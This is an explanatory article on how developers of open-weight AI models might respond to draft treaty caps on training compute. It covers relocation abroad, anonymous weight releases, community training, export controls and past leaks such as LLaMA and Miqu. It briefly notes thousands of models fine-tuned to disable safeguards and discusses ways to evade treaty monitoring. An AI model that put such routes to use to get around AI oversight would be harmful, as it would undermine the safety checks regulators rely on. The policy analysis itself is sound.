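# Relocation, anonymous release and community training as responses to treaty limits on open AI models

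## What a treaty limit on open models would restrict

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several treaties that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The treaties' main aim is to keep companies and states from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to control it. A cap would also limit which models developers could publish. People who build open models might respond by moving to a country outside the treaty, publishing weights anonymously, or pooling their hardware over the internet to train models together.

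No such treaty is in force. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They wrote fifteen articles with commentary and acknowledged that the political will for them does not yet exist. In September 2026, public debate was still about getting started. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions, while Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, pressed for urgent international legal work. National export controls on AI chips exist, but they restrict who may buy hardware, not the size of a training run. The effect of a cap on open models therefore has to be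 inferred from the wording of the drafts.

### Open weights and hosted access

Most people use AI through hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, swap in a safer version or switch the model off. A government that wants to shut down a hosted model has to deal with only one company.

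Publishing a model's weights gives up that control. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, makes a 20-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The publisher can take down its own download page, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks, which run without its servers or its consent. This is much of the appeal for users, who can study the model, adapt it and keep their data at home. But nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. It gives the example of withdrawing access to the model's programming interface, which would not stop downloaded copies from running.

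### Counting training compute

The drafts set their limits in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations on a computer. For a language model, a standard approximation gives the total from two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those N counts only the part in use.)

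By the formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, FLOP. The same model would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, the main threshold set by both MIRI and Miotti.

The drafters use compute as a proxy for the capabilities that worry them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP in advance and an inspector can check it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year unless research also stopped.

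The choice of compute threshold is also a matter of judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one plan that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and another that would set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

### The MIRI agreement

The agreement would begin with the United States and China and then take in other states. The two founders would sit on an Executive Council, each with a veto, above a Coalition Technical Body that handles the daily work. Its training rules form a ladder:

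- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without a report or approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government reports the run beforehand, with all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve it in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training, apart from exceptions the Technical Body may grant for uses such as medical technology.
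- Above 10^23 FLOP, it bans post-training: later training that improves or changes an existing model, such as fine-tuning.

The example model, at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, would require inspection. Two well-known open models would exceed the limit altogether. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

The lower cap on post-training matters a good deal for open models because the agreement defines post-training to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Anyone who continued pretraining an old open model on new text would face the limit of 10^23, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Both caps apply to a single run, and the agreement has no rule for adding up successive runs by different groups on the same weights, which is a common way for open models to develop.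 The Technical Body could propose a tighter definition to close this gap.

A second limit applies to hardware. States would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") and move it to a declared, monitored facility, where inspectors could check how the chips are used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training caps. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, training the example model would take about 44 days.

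Chips count as a cluster if they have fast links between them or are "networked to perform workloads together", even if they are not in the same room. Under that wording, a few hundred home computers training one model over ordinary broadband would form a covered cluster once their combined computing power passed 16 H100-equivalents. Their owners would then have to move the chips into a declared facility or stop training.

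#### Published weights and existing models

No article of the agreement forbids publishing weights. The subject comes up only in peripheral passages, such as an appendix of suggested preparatory steps, one of which is for the United States and China to work out standards for open-weight models and biological weapons risk. The omission fits the agreement's design, because if nobody can train a model above the level the drafters consider safe, it matters little who holds a copy of the models below it.

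Two provisions could still work as a release limit (a rule against publishing the weights of certain models), though both readings are open to dispute. Inspectors may withhold approval for a training run in the monitored band or "require modifications", and they might use that power to make a developer promise not to publish. Article I, which forbids deploying superintelligence, is less likely to work as a release limit. Article II presumes that unauthorized training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so a government could argue that releasing the resulting model counts as deployment.

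The Technical Body may test models trained within the limits and tighten the thresholds if it finds the results alarming. The new thresholds apply only to later training runs, so the agreement has no remedy if the tested model is already public.

Models from before the agreement would stay in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Because many of these have public weights, they write, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", though they think states can prevent large modifications. They accept continued use because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research towards superintelligence. That assessment is now more than a year old, and negotiators would have to repeat it. Scher and colleagues also warn that once running a model is enough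 to cause catastrophe, a treaty has to control running as well as training.

#### Research

Article VIII would restrict research that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or undermines verification. This includes "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute caps. The Technical Body would sort such work into controlled research, which it monitors, and banned research, which no party may fund, host, teach or publish. A group could therefore break the agreement by releasing better software for training over the internet, even if it stayed under every FLOP threshold.

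The ban's scope depends on a few words. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts all research on distributed or decentralized training, and also research on methods suited to consumer hardware. The MIRI text is narrower, but someone would have to decide which training methods could lead to superintelligence, and developers of general-purpose training software may not know.

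#### Non-party states

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the MIRI agreement is designed to discourage states from staying out. Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-party states would face a "presumption of denial". People in those states could still rent chips in party states through the cloud, but their use would be monitored, and the commentary raises the option of ending this access too. If a company in one country had an employee in a second who used chips in a third for banned research, each party would have to stop whatever part took place on its own territory.

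Article XII goes much further. It allows parties to act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. They would start with measures such as sanctions and could use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Combined with the presumption in Article II, this could in principle cover a laboratory that moved abroad to train an open model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A government seems very unlikely to bomb a data centre over a model weaker than ones already on the internet, but any country considering hosting such a laboratory would still have to take the threat into account.

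### Training, publishing and running

A treaty can forbid training a model, publishing its weights, or running it. The MIRI agreement concentrates on training. There is a practical case for this, because a large training run occupies many expensive chips for weeks or months, while uploading the weights takes hours and leaves little behind except the file. Anyone with a copy can then run the model at any time on a sufficiently powerful computer.

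Miotti's draft treaty, two years older than the MIRI agreement, would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate those above 10^21. Offering weights for download is a transfer in the ordinary sense of the word, which the draft does not define. The ban on possession is more drastic. The draft does not exempt models that predate it, so everyone with a copy of gpt-oss-120B on a hard drive would hold a prohibited system. This ban would close the gap that the MIRI agreement leaves around published weights, but governments could enforce it only by searching private computers, and even then only in part.

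| Act | MIRI agreement (2025) | Miotti's draft (2023) | Response that tries to preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for existing models | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Relocation; community training |
| Publishing weights | No explicit rule | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, as "transfer" | Anonymous release; relocation |
| Running a model | No ban; monitoring of large clusters | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | None directly; anonymous release keeps copies available |

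Relocation is meant to preserve both training and publishing by putting them under a different law. Anonymous release protects only publishing, and it requires that someone has already trained a model worth releasing. Community training is meant to keep training possible without a large data centre that inspectors could find. Under the MIRI agreement, anonymity would do little for the developer of a lawfully trained model, because the developer could normally publish it openly. It would matter to someone with a model from an illegal training run, or to everyone under a treaty like Miotti's.

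### Who might respond

Large firms that publish weights, such as DeepSeek and OpenAI, have produced open models well above the proposed cap. They are also the easiest developers to bind, because they have known premises, large data centres and businesses to lose. These two also have their headquarters in the two countries that would found the MIRI agreement. If such firms complied, the supply of new large open models would mostly end, even without a rule on publication. Smaller groups would be affected too, because much of what they release starts from a large firm's weights.

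Small laboratories in universities and start-ups may own or rent between a handful and a few thousand chips. Many would be above the registration limit but below the training ban, so they would have to file paperwork, admit inspectors and keep to a list of approved techniques. With few people and little fixed property, they could move abroad more easily than a large firm, but they would have more trouble buying chips there.

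Writers often confuse distributed training with community training. Distributed training spreads one run across several sites, usually large data centres under one owner. Community training, which the technical literature calls decentralized training, runs over the internet on hardware that many independent volunteers own. The monitored band of the MIRI agreement could be applied to distributed training with some effort, since the owner can let inspectors into each building. It would be harder to apply to community training, which has no training site to inspect and may have no one with the authority to sign the report.

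Individual uploaders do little or no training. They copy weights, convert them to run on smaller machines, fine-tune them at modest scale and post the results. The training caps would barely affect them. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, a person with a single H100 would have to run it continuously for about 117 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins. Only a limit on publishing or possession would restrict these uploaders.

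## Moving developers, computers and releases to other countries

A developer who wants to train above a treaty's cap could try to do so in a non-party state and publish the weights from there. Shipowners and online casinos have long registered wherever the rules suit them. An AI laboratory has more trouble doing this because it needs chips that few companies make and whose export the US government already controls. The finished model is much easier to move, since even a very large one can be sent abroad over a good internet connection in an afternoon.

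### What has to move

A full relocation involves staff, a legal entity, chips, money and a site to host the weights. These can go to different countries, and at least one government keeps some power over each of them after the move.

| Part | How it moves | Who keeps power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They emigrate or work remotely | The host state; the home state, through citizenship, property and rules on what its nationals may do abroad |
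| Legal entity | The owners set up a new parent company | The state of incorporation; the home state, if founders, subsidiaries or technology remain there |
| Chips | The laboratory ships them, buys them locally or rents them in a foreign data centre | The state where the chips stand; the United States, through export licences |
| Funding | New investors or donors replace the old ones | The investors' and banks' home states; any state able to block a later sale |
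| Hosting site | The laboratory uploads to a foreign server | The states of the server and the hosting company, until others have downloaded copies |

A model's developer, computers and download site can be in different countries. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and on 27 July 2026 put the weights, about 1.56 terabytes, on the American site Hugging Face, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A White House official alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments unfounded. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that the Chinese government can prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not regard K3 as an unacceptable risk. Washington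 could have ordered Hugging Face to remove the page, but neither government can recall the copies people have made since the release.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Supporters of open models often compare them to encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. US law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, but users soon spread PGP abroad over the internet. The US government investigated Zimmermann from 1993 until January 1996, when prosecutors dropped the case without charges. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version as books, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

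Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, instead sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, arguing that source code is speech (an argument that may or may not extend to model weights). A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government conceded the main point and let people post encryption source code online once they had notified it.

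By then, much encryption software was being developed outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, of which 167 used strong algorithms. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, wrote the library that became OpenSSL, which later secured much of the web. From the end of 1996, US rules required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical assistance with strong encryption, so an American programmer who moved to Sydney would still have been bound by them.

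An attempt at international control also failed. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. They exempted software in the public domain, and dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

Publishing model weights closely resembles publishing encryption software. Both are files that work the same in any country, and a licence requirement has little effect once copies are abroad. The comparison is much weaker for training. Young needed only a computer and some published mathematics, so the supply of foreign encryption depended only on the supply of foreign programmers, whereas training a large model also requires a cluster. In addition, the 1990s controls restricted exports from the United States, while writing encryption remained legal in Australia, Finland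 and most other places with good programmers. A broad treaty would restrict training itself in many of those countries.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners are a better test of whether heavy computing can move. They run warehouses of specialized chips that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, and they go where electricity is cheap. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to shared mining pools, estimated that China's share of world mining fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The Chinese government began a crackdown on mining in May, and by July Cambridge's estimate for China was zero. The network's total computing power fell by about half, then recovered by the end of the year as miners restarted their machines in other countries. Between April and August, the American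 share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%.

Cambridge's estimate of zero for China was probably never accurate. The estimate jumped back to 22% in September 2021, too fast for new construction, and Cambridge's researchers suspected that covert miners had been hiding their locations behind foreign addresses. In late 2025 Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put China's share at 14%, third in the world. China's government, which has unusually strong control over its power grid and internet, had removed most of the industry in a few months, but four years later a substantial part was operating there despite the ban.

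Kazakhstan turned out to be an unreliable host for Bitcoin miners. They strained its grid, and in January 2022 the authorities cut off their electricity. Cambridge estimated that the country's share of global Bitcoin mining had fallen to 13% that month.

Like the miners, a laboratory moving abroad would be shipping racks of chips towards cheap power, but its move would be harder in other ways. Mining machines were legal to buy, ship and resell almost everywhere, and no government tried to stop them at the border. Each machine works almost independently, so an owner can spread them over dozens of small sites and restart them after a power cut. Conventional training needs fast links between chips that run in step for weeks. Miners also earn money for every hour of computing, which pays for the move, whereas a laboratory that gives its model away would need other funding. The miners' move is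 good evidence that chips can be relocated quickly when host countries welcome them and no supplier objects, but it provides little evidence about relocation under a treaty, when suppliers would object.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. It then closed its Chinese offices and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Its core employees moved, and it laid off staff in China. In December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

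Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 China's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, traces two later sets of rules partly to this affair: regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, and the technology export controls proposed in October. According to Rong, a Fudan University institute called the company's manoeuvre "bathing-style" expansion overseas, meaning that a firm washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

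China undid the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore. Manus continued to operate as a Singapore company with its staff and product intact, but its founders and investors lost a payout of about $2 billion. A government that can block such sales has strong leverage over start-ups that hope to move abroad and be bought, but less over a university group or charity that plans to give its model weights away.

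Manus is also a weak precedent for moving a laboratory, because it built its agent on other companies' models and had no large training cluster to move. It took a few dozen people, some code and a share register, which are the parts of an AI company that are easy to move.

### Rules that already cross borders

Governments spent much of 2026 trying to control AI technology after it leaves their territory. A treaty's enforcers would probably start with the same measures, although none was meant to enforce a treaty.

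#### The US directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two strongest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5.

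The legal basis for the export controls was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated an AI model as a controlled item in its own right. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also held that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

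Moving its servers or office abroad would not have helped a laboratory avoid the order, because the order applied by nationality. A foreign engineer needed a licence in San Francisco as much as in Singapore. The R Street Institute argued afterwards that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods. That seems too strong, because Anthropic's servers served as a chokepoint and the company complied within hours. But the order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published Fable's weights, because the company could not have switched off other people's copies.

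#### China's draft export controls

China's draft of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, ahead of the final rules, and public consultation closed on 15 November. According to Rong, the core technology of a large model would require a licence if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for capability. The controls would apply when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it there, comes under foreign control or installs an unpublished model on foreign machines. They would not cover ordinary use of Chinese models over the internet.

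A Chinese laboratory that moved its parent company to Singapore, as Manus did, could therefore need permission to take its unpublished model with it. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt from the controls. In Rong's examples, the published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters, would be exempt. So would DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model with 1.6 trillion. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit but would not be exempt, because Baidu keeps the weights private.

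It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model's first release. It applies to technology "already" in the public domain, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. If open-source exports need a licence at all, the first upload of a restricted model may need one. Beijing would then have an effective limit on releases, which it could tighten without a new law. If first releases are exempt, a laboratory could publish its weights and then emigrate, leaving nothing to control.

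#### The US rule on remote chip access

A laboratory can rent chips abroad instead of moving them, as Chinese companies had been doing. The United States first dealt with purchases by subsidiaries. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese firms had already acquired Nvidia's best processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

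The rule of 19 November also covers rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it still applies if a data centre changes customers after buying the chips. Operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping firms from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

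Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the cluster size that states would have to register under the MIRI agreement. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would pass their cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. American officials set the threshold to hold back frontier laboratories in China. For a treaty with a cap that low, they would have to set the threshold much lower and check far more customers.

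The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips might be diverted. Buyers with an American parent can qualify for an exclusion. An American laboratory could therefore install these chips in Singapore without a licence. If it re-incorporated there, it would no longer have an American parent and would probably need a licence. A Chinese laboratory that moved its whole parent company might escape the headquarters test, but it would still face the new requirement for Singapore.

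The same rule removed the export classification for model weights, which the previous administration had created in January 2025 and the current one had never enforced. The classification had exempted open models anyway because, as Tech Policy Press noted, nobody can practically contain weights after publication. American law therefore controls chips well beyond the country's borders but hardly restricts published models.

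### Would restrictions drive innovation overseas?

Twenty-five companies and organizations released an open letter on 24 July 2026 asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Many of the signatories stood to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, Meta and the French company Mistral publish such models, and the venture capital firms among them fund start-ups that use them.

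The signatories warned about innovation in a single clause and gave no evidence. The United States had not restricted open models, so there was no exodus to measure. "Overseas" could mean several things, and testing the claim requires separating them.

The response to the June directive is decent evidence that customers might go abroad. Within weeks, foreign developers were advertising their independence from Washington. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and an article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that outlasted the order. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, predict the same for open models, arguing that other countries would adopt China's if the United States limited its own. The advertisements don't show how many customers switched, but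 the prediction is plausible.

Development might also grow abroad without anyone moving, as it did with encryption. Open-model development had largely done so by July 2026, when the strongest open model was Chinese, though no American restriction had caused this. American companies chose to keep their best models closed, while Chinese laboratories published theirs to win users, investors and recruits. Webster adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese firms to serve many customers themselves.

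The strongest reading of the letter is that laboratories themselves would leave, but there is little evidence for this. Manus is the clearest case, and it left China to get American investment, not to escape a limit on its models.

The warning assumes that other countries stay open. It is a fair objection to the United States acting alone, because users could switch to Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi the next day. It is much weaker against a treaty that includes China, since the main alternative supplier would be under the same cap. China's participation is also less unlikely than it was. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that both governments were signalling limits on open weights, for different reasons, and expected the flow of strong free models to end.

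Some of the industry's critics also oppose a ban on open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against the large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Tighter export controls would make it harder for any developer to relocate, whatever the rules on publishing models.

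### Which developers could leave

Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba publish open weights as a sideline to businesses worth far more than the models. They would stop publishing rather than give up their home markets. DeepSeek and Moonshot depend more on their models, but the Chinese government has power over their engineers, their investors and most of their computing. The 2026 rules seem designed with such firms in mind.

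Small start-ups and research groups could move more easily than large firms. A team of twenty can emigrate, and some already work remotely. They would give up grants, university posts, local customers and cheap access to cloud computing, and any investor would ask how the company could be sold. They would also lose the weights they build on if the large firms stopped publishing them.

A laboratory that already operates in a country outside the treaty would not need to move. If France stayed out of a treaty between the United States and China, Mistral, which is based in France, could hire people who wanted to leave those two countries. Growth at existing laboratories like Mistral seems more likely than many relocations, which would make the treaty's membership more important than its exit rules.

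#### Chips and power in a permissive state

The host would have to supply enough hardware. The rough estimates below are for a 90-day training run at the rate used by Scher and colleagues. The cost assumes their 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, and the power allows 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the server and cooling.

| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
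| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | $4 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | $40 million | 1.8 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | $400 million | 18 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | $4 billion | 180 megawatts |

Real runs are often less efficient, so the true figures could easily be twice as high. Even then, electricity would not be much of an obstacle in the first three rows, because many countries have factories that draw more than 36 megawatts. In the last row, the laboratory would need something like a dedicated power station, and few small states could spare one quickly.

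Chips are the harder problem. Nvidia designs most of the best ones and manufacturers in Taiwan make them, so a treaty that included the United States and had Taiwan's cooperation could stop most new sales to non-parties. But a country that already had a few thousand modern chips in its data centres when the treaty took effect could still host training runs of 10^25 FLOP for years, until the hardware wore out. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a large share of the chips in most countries, and their owners would want them for other work. Smuggling could add to the stock, although 13,000 chips would be hard to hide and to keep repaired without the manufacturer's help. How capable a model a laboratory could train on these chips would depend on how much training methods improve.

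The host government would also need a reason to accept the laboratory. It alone would face sanctions, while its rivals could download the weights and benefit as much as it did. A state might take that risk for a laboratory that served its own army or ministries, but it would then have little interest in letting the laboratory publish its best work. The most promising hosts for an open laboratory are countries that want to attract talent and expect the treaty's members to tolerate them, but they are also the most likely to give in if those members pressure them.

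### Certifying jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a way to apply that pressure. A new international body would certify states rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI, then check whether each state had suitable laws and enforced them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

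The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and countries can refuse flights from those whose oversight is inadequate. Inspectors deal mostly with regulators, so companies have to reveal fewer secrets. The proposal would also apply to a state that signs a treaty and then neglects to enforce it, which the MIRI agreement's restrictions on non-parties would not do by themselves. The threat would be serious for a host like Singapore or Brazil, which has far more at stake in trade than in AI.

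The import ban would work poorly against open models, however. A company that sells AI services needs foreign customers, but a laboratory that gives away weights exports nothing a customs officer could stop. Once people in certified states have downloaded its model, they can use it to write software or design a machine part, and the product looks like any other. Enforcers would need to trace which model contributed to which goods, and nobody can do that reliably. They could instead restrict the host country's unrelated exports, but that would be an ordinary trade sanction, which could be challenged under trade law and would be costly for the states that impose it.

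Certification also takes months, because auditors must visit a country and argue over their findings, while a release takes hours and cannot be undone. Large states might press the certifying body to pass their allies, and some governments would accept exclusion, as Iran and North Korea have for years on the international money-laundering blacklist. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a host could call its laboratory a military project to escape it.

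Refusing to sell chips avoids most of these difficulties, because chips are physical objects with few makers and the licensing system already exists. A refusal would work slowly, by preventing a host from replacing or expanding its hardware, and would not affect models that were already finished.

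## Publishing weights anonymously and keeping them in circulation

A finished model stays available as long as someone keeps a copy and lets others download it. Under a treaty like Miotti's, which would ban possessing large models, few companies would offer downloads under their own names, so anonymous users would have to distribute the models. Anonymous uploaders have already spread two well-known language models whose developers had not meant to publish them. After a large hosting site deleted its models of real people in 2025, users put thousands of them back online elsewhere.

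### From the first upload to the user

A publisher normally starts by uploading the model to a hosting site. The main one, Hugging Face, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Some people who download a model repost it on other sites, creating mirrors. Others share it through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on, so the file stays available after the first uploader goes offline.

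Volunteers then convert the model. The most common conversion, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Other people fine-tune the model or merge it with a related one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes supply chains with many such stages, often across several jurisdictions, and mentions thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A host can recognize an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but every converted version has a different hash.

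Many users never handle the weights file themselves. Some use a website or app whose operator runs the model on rented servers. Others install a program such as Ollama, which downloads a converted copy and runs it on their own computer.

Authorities have less power at each step. They can order a host to delete a page, a cloud company to close an account or a business to stop using a model, but they can do little about copies on private disks. Licence terms add little control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's open models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. An anonymous publisher would be less able than Meta to enforce a licence, because it could not sue without giving up its anonymity.

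### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four models, about 219 gigabytes, on the anonymous message board 4chan. Someone else proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page to save the company bandwidth.

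On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran a quantized LLaMA on a laptop, and hobbyists were soon fine-tuning the models at home. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites including GitHub and said it would go on sharing models with researchers. Sites removed some pages, but Meta could not stop copies from spreading over BitTorrent. In July it released the successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use, so it had little reason left to pursue the leak.

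On 28 January 2024, an account named Miqu Dev uploaded three quantized versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, without a licence or any explanation of its origin. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only through hosted access, and they spent three days arguing over whether it was a leak, an imitation or a hoax. Then Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He added that the copy carried a watermark. Mistral left the files up, and Mensch commented on the page that the uploader might consider attribution.

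Both models spread within days, but neither case shows what would happen if someone tried hard to stop the spread. Meta relied on copyright notices, Mistral responded with a joke, and no government ordered anyone to delete the weights. By the formula for training compute, the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the level the MIRI agreement bans, so the training run would have needed only inspection.

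### The models that Civitai removed

Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, tried to remove a whole class of files. It was the largest such platform in the United States, with about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million monthly visitors in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Most of its files were adapters, small add-ons that change what a larger image model produces. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site had 221,304 adapters in January 2025 and that about 15% of them imitated particular people. People used many of these to make sexual images of women without their consent.

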